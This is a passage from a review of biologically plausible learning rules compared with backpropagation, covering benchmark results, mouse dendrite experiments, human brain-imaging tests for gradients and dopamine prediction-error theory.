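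They also tried sign symmetry, in which each backward weight has the same sign as the forward weight but not the same size. The error was 37.9 percent, less than five points higher than with backpropagation. On AlexNet, an older network, sign symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation (47.6 against 49.2 percent error). In the two-weight network, feedback alignment went the wrong way at first only when the backward weight had the wrong sign. The ImageNet results suggest that wrong signs are also the main reason it does worse in deep networks.

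Sign symmetry still requires some weight transport, because the program looks up the sign of every forward weight at each step. Xiao and colleagues suggest that chemical cues could guide axons into a matching arrangement as the brain develops. This would be easier if each neuron only excited or only inhibited its targets, as most neurons seem to do.

### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

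Until recently, predictive coding had also worked on small problems and failed on larger ones. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, got much further by combining it with equilibrium propagation. Their network computes prediction errors and settles as in predictive coding, but the target only nudges the output, as in equilibrium propagation. On full-size ImageNet, a ten-layer convolutional network trained this way had an error of 33.8 percent, against 32.4 percent with backpropagation.

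| Rule | Network | Images | Error (%) | Backpropagation's error on the same network (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation (best version) | Locally connected | ImageNet | 98.3 | 71.4 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | Locally connected | ImageNet | 93.1 | 71.4 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 90.5 | 33.1 | Xiao and colleagues |
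| Sign symmetry | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 37.9 | 33.1 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 5-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 8.0 | Kerjan and colleagues |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 5-layer convolutional | ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 60.0 | 59.8 | Kerjan and colleagues |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 10-layer convolutional | ImageNet | 33.8 | 32.4 | Kerjan and colleagues |

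Two choices mattered. The first was to nudge the output toward the target's value, whereas earlier work on predictive coding had usually fixed it at that value or part of the way there. Both approaches did about equally well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, but nudging was clearly better on the harder task, the shrunken ImageNet.

The second was to nudge the output once towards the target and once away from it, and to compare the two settled states. The two-weight network shows why this helps. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 gave an estimated slope of −0.477, and lowering it to 0.49 gives −0.483. Their average is −0.480, the exact slope, because the two errors cancel. A version that needs less computation, with a single nudge randomly towards or away from the target for each image, reached 34.7 percent.

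This is the best result so far for either method, and it shows that they can learn ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because small nudges make the weight changes nearly equal to backpropagation's, so the trial mainly tested whether the approximation still works with ten layers and a hard task. The network also differs from the brain in sharing weights across the image, and the five-layer version worked with nudges as small as 0.0002, which noisy neurons would probably have trouble detecting.

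### Learning from forward passes alone

Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, proposed a more radical change in 2022, the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses real data, such as an image of a 7 labelled "7", and the other uses false data, such as the same image labelled "3". Each layer has its own measure of "goodness", for example the sum of its squared activities, so two units with activities of 1 and 2 have a goodness of 5. The layer adjusts its weights to raise its goodness for real data and lower it for false data. It then rescales its activity to a fixed length before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could separate real from false data using only the length of its input.

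No error passes from one layer to another, so the weight transport problem doesn't arise. In the basic version, however, an early layer gets no information about which features the later layers need.

*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) reviews forward-only methods and reports that they rarely match backpropagation, which it attributes to systematic errors in the weight updates, poor convergence and instability. Ikemoto's method instead uses random noise in the forward pass to estimate the forward weights. For example, if a rise of 0.1 in one unit's activity raises the next unit's input by 0.08 on average, the weight between them must be 0.8. The network can then calculate errors much as backpropagation does, without reading any weight directly. On part of MNIST, the method came within two percentage points of backpropagation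 in networks with up to four hidden layers.

Other schemes that learn the backward weights have worked on larger problems. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and others tested two on ImageNet, one of which also relied on noise, and both did almost as well as backpropagation. Feedback alignment's failure is therefore evidence against *fixed* random feedback, not against every theory without weight transport.

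### A network with separate cell types and dendrites

Few of these trials include the features that distinguish cortical circuits from ordinary artificial networks. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues built four of these features into one model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025; published in *Cell Reports* in 2026). The model's neurons come in different types, and each neuron only excites or only inhibits its targets. Signals travel up and down the network at the same time, and the upward and downward synapses have separate strengths.

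The main task was MNIST. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, two hidden layers, and ten excitatory output neurons, one per digit. Each hidden layer has 500 excitatory neurons and two groups of 50 inhibitory neurons, one that inhibits the excitatory cells' bodies and one that inhibits their apical dendrites. As in the dendritic theory of João Sacramento, Walter Senn and others, the second group learns to cancel feedback from the layer above, so the feedback left uncancelled after a teaching signal approximates each neuron's error. Each image stays on for 15 time steps while activity settles, and then the teaching signal arrives. The uncancelled feedback then raises or lowers the neuron's firing and determines how its active input synapses change.

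Galloni and colleagues call the method dendritic target propagation. They removed or replaced its parts one at a time to see which ones matter. Backpropagation trained the network of excitatory and inhibitory cells about as well as an ordinary network, so restricting the signs of the synapses had little effect on performance. Removing all the inhibitory neurons made performance much worse. A version that used only a Hebbian rule, with no feedback between layers, classified digits poorly. Its hidden neurons became selective, but many responded most strongly to something like the average picture of a digit, and some responded to more than one digit.

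Inhibition of the dendrites was essential. When the inputs to the inhibitory neurons kept their random starting strengths, the dendritic signal reflected the error poorly and accuracy was low. Both improved when a Hebbian rule adjusted those inputs. Hebb's rule could therefore help compute errors, even though it could not train the network alone.

In a second task, the network had to classify each point by which of four interleaved spirals it belonged to. Its accuracy was comparable to that of backpropagation once each excitatory neuron could also adjust its own threshold.

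The researchers then compared four rules for changing the excitatory synapses on MNIST, using the same dendritic errors:

| Rule | Accuracy | Agreement with backpropagation's weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in proportion to the dendritic error | High | Good |
| Difference in activity before and after the teaching signal | Comparable | Weaker |
| BTSP | Comparable | Intermediate, and sometimes opposite in sign |
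| BCM | Lower | Almost none |

BTSP's success is striking because it was not designed to follow a gradient. However, experiments have shown only what happens when a dendrite's voltage rises enough to cause a plateau, not what happens when it falls below rest, so the model used the rule in the first row for those negative errors. The simulation shows that BTSP can be part of an error-correcting system, but not that it can correct all errors by itself.

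Separate downward synapses were harder to make work. When their strengths were random and fixed, they matched the upward synapses less well as training went on, whereas feedback alignment relies on the match improving. A local rule that compares activity before and after the teaching signal improved the match. Galloni and colleagues rejected the noise-based schemes because real neurons share much of their noise, which would distort the estimates.

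This is the most thorough attempt here to match biology, but it was tested on digits, an easy task on which nearly every rule does well. The researchers also tried 30,000 variants of each network to find good settings, while Bartunov and colleagues tried 60 for each method.

### Why the rules fall behind

Several explanations for the gap with backpropagation have some support, and experiments have separated them to a degree.

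**Errors fade with depth.** In a network that settles, a disturbance at the output must pass down through every layer. If each layer passes on a tenth of it, a nudge of 0.001 shrinks to 0.00000001 five layers down, which is too small to change an activity near 1 stored as a 32-bit number, a format computers commonly use. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that standard predictive coding did well in shallow networks and badly in deeper ones, and that changes to the settling and the weight updates let a ten-layer network match or nearly match backpropagation. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the network and trained up to 128 layers, though only on simple tasks. Fading errors were therefore one cause of the poor performance in deeper networks, and the problem is at least partly fixable. Kerjan's network was trained on a hard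 task but had only ten layers, so combining great depth with a hard task remains to be done.

Error signals arrive distorted when the backward weights differ from the forward weights. The most direct test compared random feedback with sign-matched feedback, changing only the backward weights. On ResNet-18, giving the backward weights the same signs as the forward weights reduced error by more than 50 percentage points.

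**Differences between learning rules are harder to see on easy problems or in shallow networks.** *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* trained shallow networks to classify video clips with sound. On one dataset, with connections kept equally sparse for all three rules, accuracy was 63.9 percent with backpropagation, 62.8 percent with a form of target propagation and 58.5 percent with a Hebbian rule. Shallow networks have few layers to assign credit across, so this result does not predict how the rules would perform in deep networks.

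**Settling is slow.** Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of rounds of settling equals the number of layers. A ten-layer network nudged in both directions would need about 20 rounds for each batch of images, while backpropagation needs one backward pass. The extra computation doesn't explain a worse final score, but it limits how many settings a laboratory can try. They mention another group's reformulation of predictive coding that runs more than a hundred times faster.

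**Engineers have tuned the rest of the system for backpropagation.** On the shrunken ImageNet, changing the loss function cut Kerjan's error rate from 70.8 to 60.0 percent, while changing the learning algorithm moved it by 0.2 points or less. A new learning rule tested with unsuitable settings could easily look much worse than it is.

**Current chips favour backpropagation.** Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the chips used for AI are best at large, dense blocks of arithmetic and are poorly suited to sparse local updates at irregular times. Bartunov and colleagues could not test one variant of feedback alignment on ImageNet because its backward connections did not fit in a graphics chip's memory. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* estimates that one pass through ImageNet using neurons with realistic dendrites would take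 a month on one Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, the 50 passes that Xiao and Kerjan used would take more than four years.

### How much a trial counts for or against a theory

Bartunov and colleagues considered the objection that performance on a machine-learning task is misleading, because a model may fail for lack of other things the brain has, such as innate structure or other kinds of plasticity. They answered that adding these would reveal little if a weak learning rule was severely limiting the model. I think this is right for feedback alignment with fixed weights. On ResNet-18, it learned almost nothing, even with the same images, architecture and number of passes as backpropagation. A defender would need to show that the cortex's other features make it work, but in Galloni's trial, which added several of them, fixed feedback got worse.

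The objection is stronger for rules that depend on settling or on detailed neurons. A brain's neurons all settle at once, so the extra rounds that take a graphics chip so long might take a cortex little time, although Bartunov and colleagues doubt that settling could be fast enough for an animal that has to act in real time. ImageNet is also an odd test of a cortex, because fifty passes through it amount to about 64 million labelled pictures, and no animal learns to see from labels on that scale. A rule that fails on ImageNet might suit a different kind of experience, but its supporters would then have to show that it learns well from that kind.

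Successful results need equally careful interpretation, because the scores partly measure how much of backpropagation each method keeps. Kerjan's network uses exact copies of the forward weights in its feedback path, and its score is close to backpropagation's. Sign symmetry copies only the signs of the weights and does a little worse, while fixed random feedback copies nothing and fails. The top five guesses of Kerjan's network miss the right category for 13.2 percent of images, compared with 15.3 percent for AlexNet in 2012, but engineers have not yet trained the largest systems with the method Kerjan's network uses.

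A stronger test would train a network with the biological limits of Galloni's model on a task as hard as Kerjan's. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) moves in that direction with a model in which feedback from higher areas controls bursts, which in turn control plasticity. The model learns complex image-recognition and reward-driven tasks while signals continue to flow. It also links credit assignment to the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites, which physiologists can measure in living animals.

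## Tests for error signals in the living cortex

Error signals are hard to find in a living animal, partly because of the limits of microscopy. Another difficulty is that a neuron's teaching signal should depend on whether that neuron needs to fire more or less, and nobody knows which it is during ordinary behaviour. Valerio Francioni, a neuroscientist who worked on the problem at MIT, gave the example of learning the piano in *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Recordings from the learner's brain would show activity that changes as the playing improves, but not which neurons should fire more or less to improve it, so researchers could not recognise a teaching signal if they found one.

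### A task with a known answer for each neuron

A brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into an effect outside the body, gets round this difficulty. The experimenters write the rule that links neurons to the effect, so they know which neurons help and which hurt. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, used one to train six mice. (The numbers that follow are from this preprint. *Nature* published the final version on February 25, 2026.)

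Each mouse sat with its head fixed under a microscope and watched a striped pattern on a screen. The researchers picked two groups, P+ and P−, each made up of four or five pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the midline towards the back of the brain. The average activity of P+ minus that of P− controlled the angle of the stripes, and the mouse got a sugary reward when the stripes reached a target angle. The neurons of the two groups were mixed together and were equally active on the first day, so a mouse could not succeed by becoming generally more alert.

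Nobody knew what these neurons normally do. They only had to be active enough for the mouse to earn an occasional reward by chance. Within a week the mice were earning more rewards, mainly because the P− neurons became quieter while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

Each of these neurons corresponds to the hidden unit in the two-weight network, and the researchers chose w2, making it positive for P+ neurons and negative for P− neurons. Because w2 exists only in a computer, no feedback fibre could have grown to match it in advance, so the mouse's brain has to learn its sign from experience. P+ and P− neurons should receive the same teaching signal if the cortex gets only a scalar one, and opposite signals if it gets a vectorized one.

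### Comparing the dendrite with the cell body

The dendritic theories place the teaching signal in the apical branches, so Francioni and colleagues measured calcium at two heights on the apical dendrite of the same neuron. The lower site, on the trunk near the cell body, served as a stand-in for the cell body. Almost every burst of activity appeared at both sites, but the sizes didn't always match. Earlier work in slices had found that the upper signal is relatively large when current enters high on the dendrite and relatively small when it enters at the cell body. The upper signal's relative size is therefore a rough measure of how much input the apical branches receive.

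The researchers plotted the size of each event in the dendrite against its size near the cell body and fitted a straight line through the points. If the line predicts a dendritic event of 8 for a cell-body event of 10 and the dendrite reaches 9.5, the event has a residual of +1.5, and the researchers called it amplified. If the dendrite reaches only 7, the residual is −1, and they called the event attenuated. By design, the residual doesn't depend on the size of the cell-body event. As a check, they anaesthetised the mice, which earlier studies suggest reduces input from higher areas. The residuals dropped sharply.

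Part of the variation in the residuals was systematic. For about a fifth of 466 neurons, a simple classifier could use the activity of surrounding neurons in the two seconds before an event to predict whether the event would be amplified or attenuated. In those neurons it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used only residuals could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63 percent accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome, and trials about to succeed from trials about to fail with 57 percent accuracy in the two seconds before it. These figures are above chance but low, so most of the variation in the residuals has some other cause.

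The experiment's main comparison is between the two groups. Francioni and colleagues divided each session into two-second windows in which the stripes moved either towards the target, reducing the error, or away from it, increasing the error.

| | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| What a scalar signal predicts, for both groups | Amplified | Attenuated |
| P+ neurons, as measured | Amplified | Attenuated |
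| P− neurons, as measured | Attenuated | Amplified |

In all six mice, the two groups showed opposite patterns. This difference remained when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of window. The signs of the dendritic signals also predicted how the neurons' activity would change over the following days. This is good evidence against the idea that cortical neurons have only a broadcast signal to learn from.

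In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory neurons in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, where the apical dendrites end. These neurons carry the marker NDNF and inhibit those dendrites. Switching them on throughout the task eliminated the opposite signals, and the mice did not learn properly. Mark Harnett, who led the group, described the result in MIT's article as the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals.

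### What the dendritic signal might be

Unlike the signal in backpropagation, this one followed the rate of change of the error, not the error itself. If the stripes were 10 degrees off target and getting closer, backpropagation would push a P+ neuron to fire more, and if they were 40 degrees off and getting further away, it would push harder. The dendrites of P+ neurons were amplified in the first case and attenuated in the second. Such a signal is closer to an evaluation of the latest change than to a correction. It could still guide learning, for instance by strengthening whatever was active while the error was shrinking, but that would be a form of trial and error in which each neuron has its own score.

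The controls only partly exclude a more mundane explanation. The stripes move towards the target because the P+ neurons are collectively more active than the P− neurons, so the error falls at almost the same times as the P+ group is more active. If neurons that fire together also share some input to their apical branches, dendritic signals in each group will be amplified whenever that group is active, without any teaching signal. Matching the activity of each neuron's own cell body does not rule this out, because the activity of the rest of its group may still differ. Neurons outside both groups whose activity went along with P+ or P− had the same kind of dendritic signals, which fits either explanation. In The Transmitter, a researcher named Girardeau raised a similar concern about region CA3 of the hippocampus, where cells are so densely interconnected that what looks like independent computation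 in one neuron's dendrites could come from the surrounding network.

Knowing where the signal comes from would help settle the question, but Francioni and colleagues don't know. The candidates they list are input from higher cortical areas, chemicals such as dopamine, and the local circuit. They also leave open whether the signal guides changes in synapses or only helps determine what the neuron does at that moment.

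The experiment tested only part of what backpropagation does. Every neuron within a group counted equally, so it could show whether the dendritic signals had the right sign but not whether they had the right size. The missing test of size may matter less than it seems, since sign symmetry came close to backpropagation on ImageNet without the right sizes. The lack of depth is a larger gap. Only one connection, in the computer, separated these neurons from the outcome, and credit assignment becomes hard when there are many connections in between.

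### Blocking dendrites before and after learning

Switching on layer 1 inhibition throughout the task also made the layer 5 neurons less active, so the mice may have failed because they could no longer control the stripes, not because they could no longer learn. Researchers can separate these explanations by inhibiting the dendrites of an animal that has already mastered the task and checking whether it can still perform it.

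Eduardo Maristany de las Casas, Matthew Larkum and others ran a similar test in a frontal area of mouse cortex that helps to select actions. According to NeuroCure's *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain* (2026), the mice switched back and forth between two rules. Under the harder rule, a mouse had to lick on the side where the researchers touched its whiskers. Under the easier one, it always had to lick left. The study's preprint, *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning*, reports that switching on the layer 1 inhibitory neurons impaired relearning but did not affect behaviour the mice had already learned. In this area at least, the apical dendrites matter more for changing behaviour than for carrying it out.

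The inhibition strongly reduced calcium signals in the shafts of the dendrites but not in their spines, and it made the cells fire fewer bursts. This fits theories in which bursts or plateau potentials drive plasticity. But the mice needed the dendritic changes only to switch back to the harder rule, not to switch to the easier one. During the hard rule, spines with related functions formed clusters on the dendrites, and the clusters broke up once the mice performed the easy task. If the dendritic changes reflected a general-purpose error signal, the mice should have needed them for both switches. The inhibitory neurons seem to act more like a gate that normally keeps the dendrites quiet and opens during learning, and such a gate need not carry any information about what to learn.

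In another experiment, researchers recorded activity in the same frontal area while mice corrected a movement. The mice had learned to lick a left or right spout depending on a tone. The researchers then moved both spouts one millimetre to the right, so that the old rightward lick tended to hit the left spout. Such misses rose from 6 to 42 percent of the trials that called for a rightward lick. After about half of these misses, the mouse tried again towards the right spout.

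A small set of apical dendrites responded strongly when the mouse went on to correct a miss, but not when it gave up after the same miss, so they were not simply signaling an error. Most of the response came too late to steer the tongue. It peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick touched the spout and lasted for around half a second more. That timing fits a role in learning from the correction, but the researchers didn't block the response to see whether learning suffered. They also imaged dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days instead of in matched pairs.

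### Looking for gradients in human recordings

Researchers have to look for backpropagation in people indirectly. If the brain computes something like a gradient when it sees a picture, the gradients an artificial network computes for the same picture might predict some of the brain's activity. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues at Meta AI and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris tested this in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026).

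The researchers used two existing sets of recordings. In one, four people looked at 22,500 photographs during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head and follows changes over fractions of a second. In the other, eight people each saw 10,000 scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen and is slow but locates activity to within a few millimetres or better. The researchers then gave the photographs to DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels by matching one copy of itself to a slowly changing second copy, and recorded the activity and gradients at each layer. They compressed the gradients from about four million numbers to 300.

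For each place or moment in the recordings, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response from the model's numbers. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to photographs left out of the fitting. Earlier studies had often found that the model's forward activity predicts early visual areas best from its shallow layers and later areas best from its deep layers. If the brain also ran some form of backpropagation, each layer's gradient should appear in the area that corresponds to that layer. The gradients should also appear after the forward response, in the deep layers first and the shallow layers last.

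The first of these predictions held. Gradients from DINOv3 and seven other vision models all predicted both kinds of recording better than chance and explained some activity that the forward responses did not. This extra contribution was greatest in the later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared.

The predictions about order failed:

| | Forward activity | Gradients |
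|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an area's distance from the primary visual cortex and the depth of the layer that best predicts it (fMRI) | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Order in which the layers' predictions peak (MEG) | Shallow layers first, deep layers later | All at the same time, together with the last forward layer |

Early visual areas matched the gradients of deep layers, and later areas matched those of shallower ones. Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may have similar representations but probably learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms.

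It is reasonably clear that the gradients lack the forward order, but much less clear that they have the reverse one. The correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation between areas, and its p-value of 0.04 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Neighbouring areas also tend to respond alike, so they are not fully independent evidence.

The gradients' success in predicting brain activity is also hard to interpret. Both the gradients and the brain's response depend on the picture, so they can be related even if the brain computes no gradients. For example, a photograph that gives the model a large loss may be unusual or cluttered, and may hold a person's attention longer. During DINOv3's training, the extra contribution of the gradients peaked after 10,000 steps and then declined. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this reflects a learning signal that fades as the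 model's two copies converge. If so, the pattern is mainly a property of the model, since the brain recordings were the same throughout.

The participants in these experiments did not have to learn to see, and adults who look at everyday scenes may have few errors to correct. Raugel and colleagues describe the setting as passive viewing, although the volunteers in the scanner were doing a recognition task. The gradients also depend on the chosen loss, so a brain with another goal would have different gradients even if it ran backpropagation exactly. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can separate the layers of the cortex or detect learning signals at synapses.

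Poor timing resolution is a less likely explanation for the missing backward sweep, because the same recordings were precise enough to show the forward order. But only some theories predict a clear backward sweep. In predictive coding and the dendritic models, errors and activity settle together in every area, so a late top-down wave need not appear. The human data are therefore evidence against the cortex copying the two passes of the 1986 backpropagation algorithm, but only weak evidence against it reaching a similar result without separate passes.

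### Rules in the dendrite and sounds in the cell body

Francioni's experiment and the frontal one both start from the idea that apical dendrites are involved in learning. A study that Xu Ninglong's group in China published in *Science* on October 16, 2026 gives those dendrites a role in the decision itself. In the group's 2025 preprint, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, mice sorted sounds into two categories while the researchers imaged layer 5 neurons in the auditory cortex.

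Each mouse heard a tone and chose left or right depending on whether the tone was high or low. Occasionally, the researchers moved the boundary between high and low without warning, and the mouse had to work out the new boundary from its rewards. In an invented example, if the boundary moves from 8 to 12 kilohertz, a 10-kilohertz tone changes from high to low, so the correct choice changes even though the sound is the same. A mouse needed about two months of training to do this well, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策“微观密码”* (Zheng, 2026).

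The researchers recorded the apical dendrite and the cell body of the same neuron. The dendrite's activity mostly reflected the rule that the mouse had inferred, while the cell body's mostly reflected the sound. The two signals combined into an output much larger than their sum, and this output reflected the mouse's choice. When the researchers switched on a class of inhibitory neurons that suppress apical dendrites, the choice signal in the cell body became much weaker. Zheng reports that the mismatch between dendrite and cell body surprised the team, because their activity had usually matched in the team's earlier experiments, which did not require the mice to infer a rule.

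Other evidence suggests that dendrites compute. *Local processors*, a 2026 review of dendrites and artificial intelligence, describes human cortical dendrites in which a single branch can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. Artificial networks traditionally need a hidden layer to compute that function.

Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) goes further and reports that the brain slowly strengthens synapses to store a rule only after it has verified the rule several times. This is a plausible account of how the brain might combine quick inference with slow learning, but it is an interpretation, because the experiment measured and manipulated activity, not the strength of synapses.

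### How the results fit together

Francioni's group found neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, Meta's found that the brain's activity lacks the order of backpropagation, and Xu's found that apical dendrites carry rules. Although these findings seem to disagree, the first two could both be right even if the cortex is full of error signals. In Francioni's mice, the P+ and P− neurons lay side by side, and their dendritic signals had opposite signs. An fMRI scanner averages over many thousands of neurons at each point in the cortex, and an MEG sensor over far more. If half the neurons in a patch have a signal of +1.5 and the other half have −1.5, the average is zero, whatever information the individual signals contain. Signals that help assign credit by differing from one neuron to the next are therefore very hard for these instruments to detect.

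Xu's and Francioni's results concern the same type of neuron in different areas and tasks. The apical dendrites of auditory neurons may receive information about a rule, and those of retrosplenial neurons may receive information about progress towards a reward, because the two areas get their input from different places. One dendrite might also both affect a neuron's current activity and guide its learning. In the dendritic theory of João Sacramento, Walter Senn and others, the same feedback does both, so evidence that apical input influences current choices doesn't count against its role in learning. It does make Francioni's finding harder to interpret, since a dendritic signal that differs between helpful and harmful neurons might be part of how the mouse controls the stripes.

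Measuring synapses could distinguish between the possibilities. Wright and colleagues have followed individual synapses while mice learned, but without knowing which neurons ought to change. Combined with a brain-computer interface, the same imaging could test whether the basal synapses of P+ and P− neurons change in opposite directions after their dendrites are amplified or attenuated. Inhibiting the dendrites only after a mouse has mastered the task would test whether it needs them to perform the task, apart from any role in learning it. If the rule were changed partway through so that P+ neurons became P− neurons, a teaching signal should reverse in those cells as the mouse learned the new rule, while a signal that depends only on which neurons tend to fire together should not change.

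## Recordings of dopamine and the theory of reward learning

Teaching signals in the cortex were hard to find partly because nobody knew in advance what they should look like. For dopamine, engineers had published an equation for such a signal years before neuroscientists noticed that recordings fitted it. Dopamine is a chemical that some midbrain neurons release in many parts of the brain, most densely in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps animals choose actions. The activity of these neurons resembles the error term in an algorithm that trains machines by reward, and this resemblance is the most often cited success of comparing brains with artificial learning.

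### From animal experiments to an algorithm

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the algorithm to psychology. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue reliably predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned very little about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this blocking, and it suggests that animals learn when an outcome surprises them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in which the strength of a cue changes in proportion to the difference between the received and expected outcomes. When the outcome is a reward, this difference is the reward prediction error.

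The Rescorla–Wagner equation treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot represent when the reward arrives. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limit with temporal difference learning. Their algorithm divides time into states and gives each state a value V, the total reward to expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step from one state to the next, it computes:

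error = reward + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The value of the current state then changes by the error times a learning rate.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone, waits, and receives a drop of sugar water. The tone and the wait are two states, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the drop is worth 1. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so we can leave the value of the period before it at zero. The table gives the values at the start of each trial and the errors during the trial.

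| Trial | Value of the tone | Value of the wait | Error when the tone starts | Error when the wait starts | Error at the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial, only the drop is a surprise, and it raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to wait produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the drop arrives, which gives the tone some value. The error at the drop halves on each trial, while the error at the tone grows towards 0.81. If the experimenter withholds the drop after long training, the error at the time it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

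When some neuroscientists say that the error "backpropagates" from the reward to the cue, they mean that it moves earlier in time over repeated trials, not that it passes through the layers of a network.

### Dopamine neurons and the error term

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this error with recordings from the dopamine neurons of macaques. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded cells fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, did not change their firing in response to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. The errors in the first trial and the last row of the table follow the same pattern, as does the error of −1 for the missing drop. Other laboratories have since found this firing pattern in several species and with several recording methods,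 though many dopamine neurons outside the pathway to the lower part of the striatum behave differently.

Recordings alone could not show that animals learn from the dopamine signal. Blocking offered a test, because if one cue already fully predicts a reward, the reward produces no error and the animal should learn nothing about a second cue. To supply the missing error, Elizabeth Steinberg and others used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, a technique called optogenetics. The rats learned about the second cue. In other experiments, inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error.

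The evidence that dopamine teaches by prediction error is stronger than the evidence that the prediction is always about reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events followed which. The cues became associated with whatever came next, whether or not it was a reward, but did not acquire the value of their own that temporal difference learning requires. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues.

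### Predicting a range of rewards

Standard temporal difference learning stores one average value for each state. In 2020 Will Dabney and others proposed that dopamine neurons together learn the whole distribution of possible rewards, an idea first developed for artificial agents. In their account, neurons differ in how heavily they weigh positive errors relative to negative ones. If a cue leads to either 0 or 10 units of juice with equal probability, a neuron that weighs both kinds of error equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that weighs positive errors three times as heavily settles at 7.5, where the weighted positive error, 3 × (10 − 7.5), balances the negative error of 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, these predictions reflect how widely the rewards vary as well as their average.

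Dabney and colleagues found in recordings from mice that dopamine neurons did differ in the size of reward at which their response changed from a dip to a burst. The cells with higher switching points also responded more strongly to positive errors, as the theory predicts. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* later reported that neurons in the mouse striatum, which receives the dopamine, encoded the variance of rewards as well as their average. Destroying the dopamine input disorganised the coding of the distribution but not of the average. This is awkward for the standard theory, in which the brain uses dopamine to learn the average.

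### A model that looks backward from rewards

The most direct challenge comes from Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals do not learn by asking how often a reward follows a cue. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a reward triggers a search through memory for the events that usually precede it. The animal then converts this backward association into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

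P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each after a tone, the backward probability (that a drop was preceded by a tone) is 1. The predicted probability that a tone will be followed by a drop is then 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories made different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where signals like prediction errors are clearest. In one test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sucrose at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under temporal difference learning, the dopamine response should be largest at first and then decline a little as the mice come to expect sucrose in that place. Instead, it grew in every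 mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to be slowly learning that sucrose was good.

In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the value of the tone should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice learned the new delay and changed the timing of their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly.

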